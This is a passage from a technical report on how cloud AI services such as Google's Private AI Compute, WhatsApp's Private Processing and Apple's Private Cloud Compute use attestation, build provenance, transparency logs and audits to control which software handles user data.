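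The operator should test the exact image that goes on the list, because vLLM's automated tests mostly run in a related image that shares the release's lower layers but adds testing tools, and so has a different digest. The project also briefly tests the finished images before publishing them, but this doesn't always catch problems on particular hardware. Within days of releasing v0.20.0, vLLM published two patches because one model failed when split across several Blackwell GPUs and another ran very slowly on a different Blackwell system. A week-long approval process would have left operators with a faulty image or tempted them to turn attestation off.

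Security fixes are slower with whole images because a flaw in one small library means rebuilding, retesting and redistributing about ten gigabytes. The operator must also remember to withdraw the old digest. SUSE's image of vLLM 0.13.0 is signed and has a valid digest, but its page lists a critical vLLM flaw that version 0.14.1 fixed.

In a research cluster, users write new code all day, so neither a list of image digests nor a file-level list can be kept current. vLLM's documentation tells users who need extra packages to build their own image on top of the official one. One of its examples installs the development version of another library, so the resulting image depends on the day it is built. If 200 researchers each build two images a day, the cluster gets 400 new digests daily, and no one will review them. The operator could approve them automatically, but the list would then record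 only who built what. A file-level list would work even less well, because every newly compiled program would cause a false alarm.

The operator of a research cluster can still keep a short allowlist for the host system, the GPU driver and the software that isolates containers from each other, since users don't change these. User code then runs without approval but with limited access to the network and to other people's data. Recording the digest of each user's image takes little effort and helps an investigator after an incident. The operator can keep the most valuable weights encrypted and have a key server release the keys only to machines running an approved production image. That rule will frustrate researchers who need to experiment on those weights with new code, and for them the operator has to rely on access controls and code review instead of an allowlist.

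## Google's authorisation of builds by their origin

Google could not keep a list of approved digests by hand. It launches more than 4 billion containers a week (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025, *How Google Does It*), and although many of these run the same program, teams across the company keep releasing new versions. Google therefore approves software by its origin. A program may run if Google's own build system compiled it from reviewed source code, whatever its digest.

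Google calls this check Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), after Borg, the system that schedules its internal jobs. Google (2019) presented it as a way to reduce insider risk, the risk that an employee, or an outsider using an employee's account, misuses internal access to reach user data.

### From source code to a running job

Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the path as it stood in May 2024:

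1. An engineer proposes a change to the central code repository, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it.
2. The build system compiles the code in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request the build. It signs a provenance record, which lists the source code, the dependencies, the build settings and the digests of the resulting files.
3. The program goes into a container image, and the team responsible for the service asks Borg to run it under a service identity. This identity determines which data the program can reach.
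4. Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, asks BAB whether the image and its configuration meet the policy for that identity.
5. If they do, Borg Prime issues a certificate that the job uses to identify itself to other services. If they don't, the job doesn't start.

Each service's owners write its policy, and changes to it also need review. By default, a policy has three requirements. The provenance must lead back to readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months. The source must come from an agreed place in the repository, which generally means someone has reviewed it. The configuration, including the command-line arguments, must go through the same review. By contrast, an operator can change vLLM's command-line arguments without changing the image's digest.

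If 500 services each released one build a week, a list of digests would need 26,000 new entries a year, while the 500 policies could stay the same. BAB therefore avoids the false alarms that Keylime users see when their list is out of date.

A build can meet the policy's requirements and still be flawed or malicious. The three defaults don't restrict a build's age, so old builds with known flaws qualify, as they do with signed packages, unless the service's owners add a rule against them. Two engineers who conspire can write and approve a malicious change. Google also admits that it often can't apply the same review to every change that outside developers make to open-source code, and machine learning services import a lot of such code.

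### Daily checks, emergencies and research code

BAB blocks jobs only when they are about to start. At least once a day, it checks whether jobs that may still be running comply with the current policy. It notifies the owners of any that no longer do, but doesn't stop the jobs. A policy change therefore can't halt a training run that has been going for weeks, but a job with a forbidden build can continue until somebody stops it.

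Google introduced the system in a dry-run mode, which recorded violations without blocking anything. Lees and Chuvakin write that this exposed outdated software but left the operations team spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now usually have a short trial before enforcement begins. (Their account mixes the internal system with a similar product that Google sells to cloud customers.)

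In an emergency, an engineer can bypass the check by setting a flag and giving a reason. BAB then logs the job with a reference to a snapshot of the job's code, and alerts both the central security team and the service's owners. The bypass also lets Google deploy software if BAB itself breaks down. An attacker could use it too, but that would trigger the same alerts.

Google makes a standing exception for machine learning code that engineers repeatedly revise and rerun, because human review before every run isn't practical. It uses other controls for this code, but Google Cloud doesn't describe them. Development jobs without access to sensitive data can also run under looser rules. Most of Google's teams share one repository and one build system, but Google still hasn't found a way to approve all research code before it runs.

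### What an outsider can confirm

Google has put the main ideas behind BAB into an open specification called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which grades the evidence about how software was built. A reproducible build, which yields exactly the same file each time the same source is compiled, provides a different kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What an outsider can confirm | What the outsider still has to trust |
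|---|---|---|
| SLSA build level 1 | The producer has stated how it built the file | The producer's word, since the statement may be unsigned |
| SLSA build level 2 | A hosted build service signed the statement, and nobody has altered it since | The build service and the developers who use it |
| SLSA build level 3 | The same, from a service that isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from developers | The build service's operator |
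| Reproducible build | The published source compiles to exactly this file | The source code and the compiler |

An outsider can't tell from a signature whether a build service isolates its builds, so they need an audit of the service to rely on SLSA's build level 3. The build levels also don't require source code review, which BAB's default policy generally requires. SLSA now has separate levels for the handling of source code.

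To check a reproducible build, an outsider compiles the source with the same compiler and settings and compares the result's digest with the original's. If they match, the original build system added nothing to the binary, and the outsider doesn't have to trust whoever ran it. Developers have to make the build reproducible first, because a timestamp or a different file order can change the digest. Someone must also rebuild every release to check it, whereas a build service signs provenance automatically.

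Reproducible builds are of little use to the public if the source code is secret. Most of the code for Google's services is private, so only people Google gives access to could rebuild it.

### How Private AI Compute admits a server

Private AI Compute, which Google launched in November 2025, runs Gemini models in the cloud for phone features that handle private data such as messages and screen contents. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises that nobody except the user, not even Google, can access this data. BAB can't guarantee that alone, because an administrator who controls a machine could read the memory of a correctly built program. Google therefore added hardware attestation.

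The front-end servers, which receive requests from phones, and the servers that route requests and filter answers run in confidential VMs on AMD processors. The models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google has hardened the TPU machines so that administrators can't open a command line on them, and it calls their protection comparable to that of a typical confidential VM. Their attestation starts from Titan, a security chip that Google also designed. An outsider therefore has to rely on Google alone for the TPU machines, whereas AMD's hardware backs the front end's evidence.

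NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design for Google. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explain how a front-end server gets access to a user's request:

1. The server starts in a confidential VM and sends its signed attestation report to Borg Prime.
2. Borg Prime checks that the server is running the right software on genuine hardware. If so, it issues a signed token that expires after a limited time.
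3. The phone encrypts its request for a public key that is already in its software. The matching private key is in Keystore, Google's internal key service.
4. The server presents its token to Keystore, which then performs the decryption for it.

The servers behind the front end also need Borg Prime's approval before they can exchange data with it. Google says it issues these credentials only if a machine's attestation matches "internal reference values", but doesn't say who sets those values or how.

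In this design, the phone trusts a key instead of comparing digests itself. Google, which is both the verifier and the provider of the reference values, decides which software may use that key.

Google also rules out human access to user data in an emergency. If an engineer used BAB's emergency flag to start an unreviewed front end, that build would presumably get no credentials unless somebody had also added it to the reference values.

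### What the reviewers found

According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review between April and September 2025. They spent 21 days on the architecture, 20 on the software for attested connections, 44 on other components, including the front end and the transparency log, and 15 on the public summary. The AMD platform and the phone apps were out of scope.

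Anderson and colleagues reported eleven problems, none of high or critical risk. Two were in the library that sets up attested connections, where an attacker could exhaust a program's memory by sending too many messages or too much attestation data. Both are rated medium risk in the findings table but low risk in the summary. The library also failed to verify a complete record of the exchange between the two sides, which might allow attacks on the protocol.

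The reviewers also described a problem that they didn't count as a finding. One function checks that an encrypted connection belongs to the machine that passed attestation. If no attestation had succeeded, the function had nothing to check and reported success. Other code should prevent this situation, but the reviewers recommended that the function report a failure if it occurs.

They also found problems with the transparency log, an append-only record that Google keeps of its approved binaries. The instructions for auditors didn't explain how to check the keys that sign the approvals, so an approval signed with an attacker's key would have passed. The example also skipped the check that an entry appears in Rekor, a public log. The checking tool printed any text it received, which an attacker could use to display a false confirmation. It was unclear whether the log covered every configuration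 package that could affect security.

An auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to run these checks, so only Google and the people it admitted could verify the binaries. Even the consultants doing the review depended on Google's tools. To show that a crash wouldn't save users' data, Google crashed three programs while the consultants watched by screen share.

Google says it has corrected the checking tool. When the report came out, it was still working on limits to stop the memory attacks and on a fix for the incomplete record. It already published the digests of its server programs before the programs handled any traffic, and it promised that a later release would let outside experts inspect attestation evidence.

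### Internal and public reference values

Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google has robustly limited the risk to user data unless Google, "as a whole organization", decides to expose it. Google could, for example, have Borg Prime issue a token to a modified front end that copies every request. The reviewers consider this power unavoidable because a model has to work on readable data, so whoever makes the chips can always build in a leak, and cryptographic alternatives are millions to billions of times too slow.

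The argument is convincing about hardware, but it doesn't follow that the reference values have to be internal. Building a secret channel into a chip takes far more preparation than modifying a front end, which needs only a new build and Borg Prime's approval. If phones accepted only builds on a public list, Google would have to publish the modified build's digest before any phone would send data to that build.

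Internal values protect well against a lone employee, because Google manages Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPU hardware under separate procedures that no single insider can override. They give much less assurance to a regulator or customer who doubts Google itself. An audit helps, but it examines only the software from a particular period. New builds can join the approved set without a new audit, so the audit covers less of the running software with each release.

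A small company called sol pbc made the opposite choice for its journal app, which can send work to an AI model on rented machines. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains that the accepted values are part of the app's open-source release. The company can't change them without visibly shipping a new version, and if a check fails, the app sends nothing. However, the company may have to delay a new server build until users update their apps, or keep old servers running for those who haven't. That is tolerable with one small model but awkward for Google, which updates its servers often and serves many phones.

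A public log avoids this delay, because the operator can add a build without updating every phone. Google moved towards this on 23 September 2026, when it announced its plans for the service in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), Google has published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of another independent audit. Phones will be able to verify the software before they send personal data.

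This would take the final decision away from Borg Prime, but somebody would still have to examine the recorded builds. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how an auditor can do this for services with public source code. The auditor compares the digest in the attestation with the digest of a build made from the source, and public logs preserve the evidence for later checks. If Google publishes the digests but not the programs, outsiders can see that the software has changed but not how.

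The new memory feature makes these checks more important. Until now, the service has erased a user's data after each task, so a malicious build could have copied only the requests it handled. Google plans to store a user's encrypted context between sessions, with the keys on the user's devices. A protected server will decrypt the context when a model needs it, so a malicious build that passed the check could copy months of personal history at once.

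Google has already helped to build a more open system for Apple's private AI service. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say the two companies developed open-source host software for the service on Google Cloud. Apple promises in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* to publish all the binaries.

Google may also be able to rely less on its own hardware for evidence about TPU machines. It has announced the TPU 8tx, a system for cloud customers in which AMD processors check the identity and security settings of each TPU before giving it access to protected memory. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* says key security details remain unpublished.

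## WhatsApp's Private Processing

Private Processing is Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp, in which the user's phone checks the server's software. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, but a language model on Meta's servers has to read the text when a user asks for a summary of unread messages or for help with wording. The service handles these requests in confidential VMs on AMD processors, with NVIDIA H100 GPUs for the models. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated 20 October 2026) shows how the service divides its software into parts with separate digests and release schedules.

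A phone sends its request to a VM called the orchestrator, which forwards it to other VMs, called predictors, that run the models. The phone accepts a build if Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has logged and signed the build's digest recently enough and Meta hasn't withdrawn the build since. The phone has no list of approved digests.

### From the launch digest to the container

A predictor starts in five steps:

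1. The AMD processor computes the launch digest over the VM's firmware, kernel, initial file system (initrd) and kernel command line.
2. Code in the initial file system hashes the root file system, which contains the rest of the base operating system, and compares the result with a SHA-256 hash stored in the initial file system.
3. The VM checks its GPU against NVIDIA's reference values and shuts down if the check fails.
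4. The package loader, a program in the root file system, takes the serving container and other packages from a folder shared with the host. It hashes each package and compares the result with the package's manifest and Cloudflare's signed record.
5. The attestation agent, also in the root file system, gathers the signed records for everything the VM has loaded and includes them in the evidence it sends to each client.

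The first two steps give the entire base image one digest, because the launch digest covers the initial file system, which contains the hash of the root file system.

The processor measures the base image directly, but the launch digest doesn't cover the container. For the container, the processor signs only what the agent supplies. The agent puts a hash of its own public key and a hash of the records it has gathered into a free field in AMD's signed report. The phone can rely on the agent because the agent is part of the measured base image.

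This arrangement lets Meta build, test and release containers separately from the base image and run different container versions on the same base. A VM loads its container once, at boot, and Meta has to reset the VM to change the container. The agent's records therefore stay accurate for as long as the VM runs.

The base image also contains the rules for which log messages may leave the VM. To export more of them, an engineer would have to change the image and record its new digest. With an ordinary vLLM container, an operator can turn on request logging without changing any digest.

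For the GPU check, Meta downloads NVIDIA's manifests in advance and the host passes them to the VM at boot. The checking code also has a fixed list of the VBIOS and NVSwitch versions that Meta uses in its data centres. (NVSwitch chips connect the GPUs within a server.) The VM will reject an older version that Meta has removed from the list, even if NVIDIA still approves it.

The fixed list makes GPU firmware updates slower. Meta has to release a base image that accepts both the old and new versions, upgrade the GPUs, and remove the old version in a later image. Phones don't need an update because the VM checks the GPU for them.

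### A namespace for each part

Cloudflare's log has a separate namespace for each kind of artifact, and the signed record of a digest includes its namespace. Meta listed twelve namespaces in October 2026:

| Artifact | Namespaces | What researchers can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Base images for the orchestrator and predictor | 2 | The binaries |
| Containers for the orchestrator and predictor | 2 | The binaries |
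| Predictor's run-time kernel cache | 1 | Probably the binaries, since Meta says it keeps no code private |
| Language model | 1 | Only the digest |
| System prompts (standing instructions to the model) | 1 | Only the digest |
| Revocation list | 1 | The list |
| Certificates of Meta's AMD processors | 1 | The authorised identities |
| Integrity rules, integrity database and trending topics | 3 | At least the digests |

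Namespaces prevent a client from accepting validly signed software that was built for a different purpose. The phone accepts only the orchestrator's namespace for the VM it connects to. If someone redirected the phone to a genuine VM with another role, the phone would refuse to send it any messages.

Meta runs its models on vLLM, which compiles some GPU code at run time. Meta gives the compiled kernels their own namespace, which lets it log them as a fixed artifact. The VM checks the kernel cache's digest before loading it. The log covers only kernels that Meta compiled in advance, so a kernel the server compiled later would have no entry.

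Separate namespaces also save work when only one part changes. A security fix for the Linux kernel requires a new base image but not another copy of the model, which may be many gigabytes. As with any list of separate digests, some permitted combinations may be untested.

### Expiry and revocation

Meta releases a base image every week to pick up the latest kernel updates, and each image expires after a few weeks. It updates models irregularly, and they remain valid for months. Both validity periods start when Cloudflare signs.

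*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security consultancy NCC Group, found in April 2025 that every type of artifact was valid for 90 days. Meta had cut the limit for VM images to three weeks by the time of *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits. With weekly releases, this reduces the number of valid base images for each service from about 13 to three, so a dishonest host has fewer old images to choose from.

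A three-week limit also leaves some room for delays. If Meta logs an image on day 0 and misses the releases due on days 7 and 14, it still has until day 21 to replace the image everywhere. After that, phones will refuse servers that still run the old image, even though nothing on them has changed.

Expiry is too slow if someone finds a serious flaw the day after a release, so Meta keeps a single revocation list for all artifacts. It publishes a new list every three hours, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours. The server sends the list with its evidence, and the phone checks the list's signature and confirms that none of the server's artifacts are on the list.

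A dishonest host could keep presenting the last list issued before a withdrawal until its signature expired. A withdrawn build could therefore remain usable for up to 24 hours after Meta's decision, if the next list reflects the withdrawal. Without revocation, it could remain usable for up to three weeks.

Because the signatures expire quickly, Meta has to keep publishing lists even when there is nothing to revoke. That comes to 2,920 lists a year, compared with 52 base images for each service. If publication stopped, phones would begin to reject servers with the newest list after 21 to 24 hours, and every server would fail at about the same time.

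Expiry works only if the verifier has the correct date. Phones usually do, but the orchestrator also has to check the predictors, and a VM normally gets its time from the host. Meta first fixed this by having the orchestrator use the later of its own time and the time in the phone's request. The VM now also gets an authenticated timestamp over the network at boot and counts forward from it with a processor counter that the host can't influence.

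Meta can replace servers this often because each request is independent. It starts VMs with the new software, sends new traffic to them and shuts down the old ones.

### How a phone accepts a build it has never seen

The WhatsApp app contains AMD's root key, Cloudflare's public key, the minimum versions of AMD's firmware and the required security settings. It uses them to check a server as follows:

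1. The phone sends a fresh nonce when it opens the connection. A relay run by another company, Fastly, hides the phone's network address from Meta while Meta selects a server.
2. The attestation agent creates a new key pair and asks the AMD processor for a signed report. The report includes the launch digest and ties the agent's public key and its records, including the nonce, to this connection.
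3. The phone checks AMD's signature, the firmware versions, the settings and the nonce.
4. It confirms that the measured digest matches the one in Cloudflare's signed record, that the record belongs to an accepted namespace and that it hasn't expired.
5. It checks the revocation list. If everything passes, it sends the request, encrypted so that only this VM can read it. If any check fails, it closes the connection.

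The orchestrator performs the same kind of check on a predictor before forwarding any messages to it.

Suppose the limit is three weeks, a user last updated WhatsApp in September, and Cloudflare signs a new base image on 5 October. On 20 October the phone accepts a server running this image, although the image's digest didn't exist when the user updated the app. On 27 October the phone rejects the same image because more than three weeks have passed since Cloudflare signed it.

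Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that the phone takes digests from signed records so that Meta can upgrade its servers smoothly. If the app contained the digests, as sol pbc's journal app does, new servers would have to wait for app updates. The reviewers say these updates can take up to three months to reach users' devices. Meta would release about 13 base images in that time.

This convenience makes acceptance weaker evidence that the software is safe. With a list in the app, someone has approved each digest before the phone uses it. Cloudflare signs a digest without judging the software, so a malicious build with a valid log entry would pass. The log makes such a build discoverable, but the build may have handled many messages before anyone examines it.

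### What outsiders can inspect

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promised that independent researchers would be able to verify the system continuously. If the orchestrator and predictor each get a new base image every week, researchers would have 104 images a year to verify, as well as the containers and kernel caches.

Meta archives each auditable artifact before submitting its digest to Cloudflare, and later releases it to researchers it considers eligible. It can delay the release if the artifact contains a fix for a flaw that another company hasn't yet announced. Meta says such delays typically last up to 90 days. An image could therefore go into service, expire after three weeks and be followed by a dozen newer images before an outsider saw it. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay. They also suggested that, when Meta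 can't release an image in time, it pay an independent reviewer to examine the changes and publish the result.

Meta keeps the models and system prompts private. An outsider can see from the log when a model changed, but not what changed. Meta says the models and prompts contain no code. The predictor loads weights in the safetensors format, which can't run code, unlike the format it used before the Trail of Bits review.

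A model can affect privacy even if it contains no code. Some features let the model search the web, and the VM sends the query in readable form to Meta's other servers, which pass it to a search company. The model generates the query from the user's prompt and the conversation, so the words that leave the protected VM depend on a component that outsiders can't inspect. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries. Users can see the queries and turn web search off.

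They can also turn on reports, which are off by default and record what the app sent and which servers processed it. Each report includes AMD's attestation, the digests, and Cloudflare's signatures and timestamps, so a researcher can check which logged build handled a particular request.

The log's reliability depends heavily on Cloudflare's honesty. In many transparency logs, the entries form a Merkle tree, so anyone can check that an entry is in the log and detect if the operator later removes or changes one. Cloudflare's log is a simple list instead, according to a footnote in Meta's white paper. The phone can verify from the signature that Cloudflare signed a digest, but it can't check whether the digest also appears in the log that researchers read.

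Bakos Lang and colleagues criticised Meta's documents for using the term "inclusion proof", which normally implies a Merkle tree. They also pointed out that Cloudflare has a contract with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users, so users rely on the risk to Cloudflare's reputation to deter it from helping Meta deceive them. In response to a similar finding from Trail of Bits, Meta said that two companies would have to work together to compromise the system. Meta plans to make the log cryptographically verifiable.

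Even with these limits, Meta can't deploy a new build to phones without another company's signature, which ties the build to a digest that researchers can compare with the released binary.

### What the two reviews found

Trail of Bits and NCC Group both reviewed the service before launch, with access to its source code. Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks and found 28 issues, eight of high severity. Meta fixed 16, partly fixed four and left eight open, all of low or informational severity. NCC Group spent 115 person-days and reported 21 findings, none above medium risk. Meta fixed 16 of these, accepted the risk of four and had yet to fix one.

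heise online's *Writing Help* adds the two totals to get 49 vulnerabilities. The number of distinct problems is smaller because the reviewers found several of the same ones. For example, both found that phones accepted old images indefinitely and that they didn't properly verify the version of AMD's firmware.

Several problems came from data that the host gave the VM outside the measured image, such as settings and hardware descriptions. If such data can change what the VM does, a dishonest host may be able to take control of it without changing the launch digest.

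| Input that escaped measurement | Why the digest missed it | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The VM read them from a file supplied by the host | Accepted only a fixed set of names, with short values and no special characters |
| Hardware description tables (ACPI) | The host supplied them during boot | Put their expected digest in the measured image and had a new boot loader check them |
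| Data through input/output ports | The kernel left unnecessary channels to the host open | Limited the kernel to a list of permitted ports |
| Network interfaces | The VM activated interfaces that the host added | Blocked their creation |
| File names in model and prompt packages | The digest covered the files' contents but not their names | Left the issue open, citing code reviews and the absence of code in these packages |

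Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* draws from these cases the general rule that developers should measure every input or treat it as potentially hostile. Meta used both approaches. The hardware tables rarely need to change, so Meta could add their digest to the image. The environment variables include network addresses, which Bakos Lang and colleagues say may change quickly and reveal details of Meta's internal systems. Measuring the variables would have required a new reference value for every change, so Meta restricts what they can contain.

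Measuring an input gives the operator another digest to maintain and adds a possible cause of false alarms. Restricting the input avoids both, but the checking code then has to reject every dangerous value. An auditor can at least examine that code, because it is part of the measured image.

Other problems involved the rules for accepting evidence. The phone skipped the log check if the server sent no signed record, and it ignored namespaces, so it could have accepted a build from an unmonitored test log. The attestation contained no nonce, which allowed replay. The model servers didn't verify their GPUs at all. If a model or prompt package failed its check, the server produced an error message but started the main service anyway. Meta fixed all of these problems. Trail of Bits says tests with faulty or malicious inputs could have caught many of them, whereas tests of normal operation would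 pass even with a check missing.

The phone also couldn't tell Meta's processors from other genuine AMD processors of the right kind. Someone who extracted the signing key from a chip elsewhere could have forged an attestation that looked valid. Meta now logs digests of the certificates for the processors it uses, which makes an unexpected chip easier to detect. Hess and colleagues still considered the problem only partly fixed, because the log doesn't prove that nobody tampered with a processor before Meta enrolled it.

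### Images that outsiders can't rebuild

Trail of Bits also rated the lack of reproducible builds as high severity. At the time of the review, an engineer compiled the VM's firmware by hand, and the deployment process fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues thought a single engineer could have added malicious code with little chance that anyone, including Meta's own security staff, would ever find it. The log would have recorded the resulting digest correctly, but no one could have traced the binary to its source.

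Meta now builds the binaries automatically from version-controlled source code or checks them against version-controlled lists of digests. It also verifies build provenance. This makes it much harder for one employee to insert a change unnoticed. Moving the predictor to vLLM helped too, because outsiders can read vLLM's source code.

Hess and colleagues nevertheless recorded the finding as only partly fixed. The base image combines public CentOS Linux packages with programs that Meta compiles itself, and outsiders can't yet rebuild the whole image and get the same digest. They can confirm that the binary Meta released is the one in the log, but they have to analyse its machine code to learn what Meta's own programs do. The reviewers warned that changing a single instruction could create a backdoor.

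The weekly schedule makes this analysis harder. If an auditor needs a month to examine a base image thoroughly, the image will expire before the audit ends. Comparing each image with the previous one saves time, and separate namespaces show which parts have changed. But a new compiler version can alter many binaries whose source code has not changed. With reproducible builds, the auditor could review the source changes instead. Bakos Lang and colleagues recommended open-source code and reproducible builds for every artifact, including those Meta keeps private. As a more limited step, they suggested that Meta deposit the private models and prompts with a third party, so that someone could later prove exactly what a server had run.

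## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple launched it in 2024 on its own chip, operating system and serving software, so it could leave out parts that would be hard to verify. Meta, by contrast, has to combine AMD processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Linux packages in one system and approve them all. In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, on hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google, without changing its privacy promises.

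People who turn on Apple's AI features use PCC more than they might expect. For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that it proofreads text on the device but uses PCC to summarise emails. The software doesn't show users where a request is processed, and it has no setting that keeps all processing on the device.

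### A list that the server enforces

A PCC server runs a reduced, hardened version of the foundations of iOS and macOS. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that every program on the server must appear in a trust cache, a list of the digests of permitted programs. Apple signs the trust cache and approves it for one particular server. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips, loads the trust cache, and nobody can change it while the server runs.

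A server goes through these steps before it receives a request:

1. The start-up code checks Apple's signature on the boot manifest, which identifies the software for this server, and starts only that software.
2. A set-up program installs the remaining system software and services. These come as cryptexes, which Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes as signed, sealed bundles of code and data.
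3. The operating system refuses to run any program that isn't in a trust cache.
4. The server produces a signed attestation that covers all its code.
5. The user's device compares the measurements in the attestation with a public log of releases. If they match one, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it.

A PCC server checks each program against its trust caches before running it, so the device verifying the server only has to check that the release is a recognised one, not compare the digest of every program. Suppose a release contains 1,500 programs and someone copies one more onto the server. A server monitored by Keylime would run the extra program and then fail attestation. A PCC server would block the program and still pass attestation, which is correct because nothing unapproved has run.

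openEuler's digest lists work in a similar way when appraisal is on, but its package tools can load another signed list at any time. Apple can fix the list because its servers have one job. A general-purpose server, where administrators install packages and users compile programs, would soon become unusable under the same rule.

As with IMA, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running system might get around the list without changing the attestation.

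### What Apple left out

Apple also blocks just-in-time compilation, in which a program creates new machine code while it runs. vLLM depends on this technique for many of its GPU kernels. Apple wrote its own machine learning software for its own chips, so it didn't have to support every model and GPU that vLLM's users might choose.

PCC servers have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. The only log entries and metrics that can leave a server are those Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. The disk's encryption keys change at every restart, so data written before a restart can't be read afterward.

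These restrictions shorten the list, but they also limit how Apple's engineers can respond to an outage. They can't log in and run a diagnostic program, and they can't set a flag to bypass the check, as Google's engineers can with Binary Authorization for Borg. If they need a new tool, they have to put it in a new release and log it.

### The public log and the pace of releases

Apple can release new server software without first updating users' devices, because each device looks for the release in the log. WhatsApp does the same with Cloudflare's signed records. Apple says its log is append-only and that nobody can remove a release without detection. Outsiders can check this with Apple's tools, whereas Cloudflare's log for WhatsApp is a plain list.

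Apple can log a release before outsiders can examine it. It promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. If Apple logged a release on 1 March, devices could be sending it personal data as late as 30 May without anyone outside Apple having seen the code.

Apple approves each server's boot manifest individually, so two servers with identical software have different manifests. Apple's security guide includes a method for deriving a release from these approvals, according to a copy of its contents list from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy changes. Presumably this lets all servers with the same software share one log entry, so the log grows with the number of releases rather than servers.

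Neither Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* nor its June 2026 announcement gives a release schedule or the number of releases so far, but anyone with a suitable Mac can use Apple's tools to count the releases in the log. The release rate affects how much unexamined software could be in use. If Apple made a release every week and always took the full 90 days to publish each one, 13 releases would be waiting for publication at a time, compared with about seven if it made a release every two weeks.

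The model may change less often than the software around it. Dittmar and colleagues repeated some of their requests between December 2025 and early March 2026 and got the same answers each time.

### What the research environment lets outsiders check

Apple's Virtual Research Environment runs PCC software in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Apple had to adapt the kernel and boot process, but the software above them runs as it does on a real server. A researcher can:

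- check that the log is consistent and list its releases
- download the binaries for a release and start it
- send requests to a demonstration model
- modify the software and watch it in a debugger

A researcher can look for a remote shell in the software image, or send a request and see what the server writes to disk or tries to send out. Apple also publishes the boot loader and the Secure Enclave's firmware unencrypted. It releases the source code of some security-critical components, including the program that filters outgoing logs and the code that creates and checks attestations.

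Apple pays up to $1 million for finding a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges, and up to $100,000 for finding a way to run unattested code from a privileged position in the network.

A researcher at the security firm Sentry used the environment to find a flaw in the program that sets up a server at start-up, and Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. The flaw let someone who controlled the server's configuration write files with full privileges and redirect the server's operational data to their own machine. In the published source code, a function that should have validated part of the configuration was empty, which helped explain the flaw.

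The flaw resembles the unmeasured inputs that auditors found in WhatsApp's service. A trust cache limits which programs run, but an approved program may still read a file that an attacker has planted.

A virtual machine can't show whether Apple's physical servers are genuine, so Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server arrives at the data centre. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys, and devices reject servers without one. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that provisions PCC servers. The report (Apple, 2026) covers the year to 30 April and provides evidence about Apple's procedures, but it doesn't show what each binary does.

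### Binaries that outsiders can't rebuild

Outsiders can't reproduce Apple's published binaries by compiling its source code. Apple releases only part of the source, and Dittmar and colleagues report that its builds aren't reproducible. The binaries also lack symbols, the names of functions and variables that would help a researcher understand the machine code.

flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a blog post from June 2026, concludes that nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source is what runs. That is correct, but devices do confirm that the logged binary is what runs, and researchers can examine that binary directly. They can trace how it handles a request, compare it with the previous release and test it in the research environment. As with WhatsApp's images, this is harder than reviewing source code.

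Dittmar and colleagues found a case in which the live service didn't behave as the published source suggested. To make a request, a device sends PCC a one-time token and a long-lived token that shows the device may use the service. The researchers overwrote parts of the long-lived token with zeros, and the service still answered when the signature was blank, although the published source contains a check of that signature. They could also use a one-time token between two and five times.

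The missing check did little harm, because an attacker would still have needed a valid one-time token. Apple clarified its documentation but didn't change the checks. A reproducible build might not have exposed the missing check, because the source can match the binary exactly even if a setting turns the check off. PCC does have settings that operators can change while a server runs, according to the guide's contents list.

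Husain and Nguyen (2026) argue in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* that even a perfect match between source and binary would not guarantee privacy. They discuss Apple Reference Image, a feature that proves a photograph came from a genuine iPhone camera. PCC has to read the raw picture to produce the final image, so an Apple-approved program could also learn from the picture or keep a copy.

To demonstrate this, Husain and Nguyen built two small servers that process photographs. One deletes everything afterwards, while the other also computes a training step for a small neural network and stores part of the gradient, the numbers that specify how to adjust the network. They put both servers' digests in their own log and sent each server 27 photographs. The test client accepted both servers, which returned byte-for-byte identical pictures.

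The stored gradient was as good as a copy of the reduced photograph. In the type of network they used, each neuron's weight gradient equals its bias gradient multiplied by the input:

weight gradient = bias gradient × input

Dividing the first by the second therefore gives back the input. The stored data for a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and four bytes per value, takes up 48 kilobytes. Husain and Nguyen recovered each reduced picture almost perfectly.

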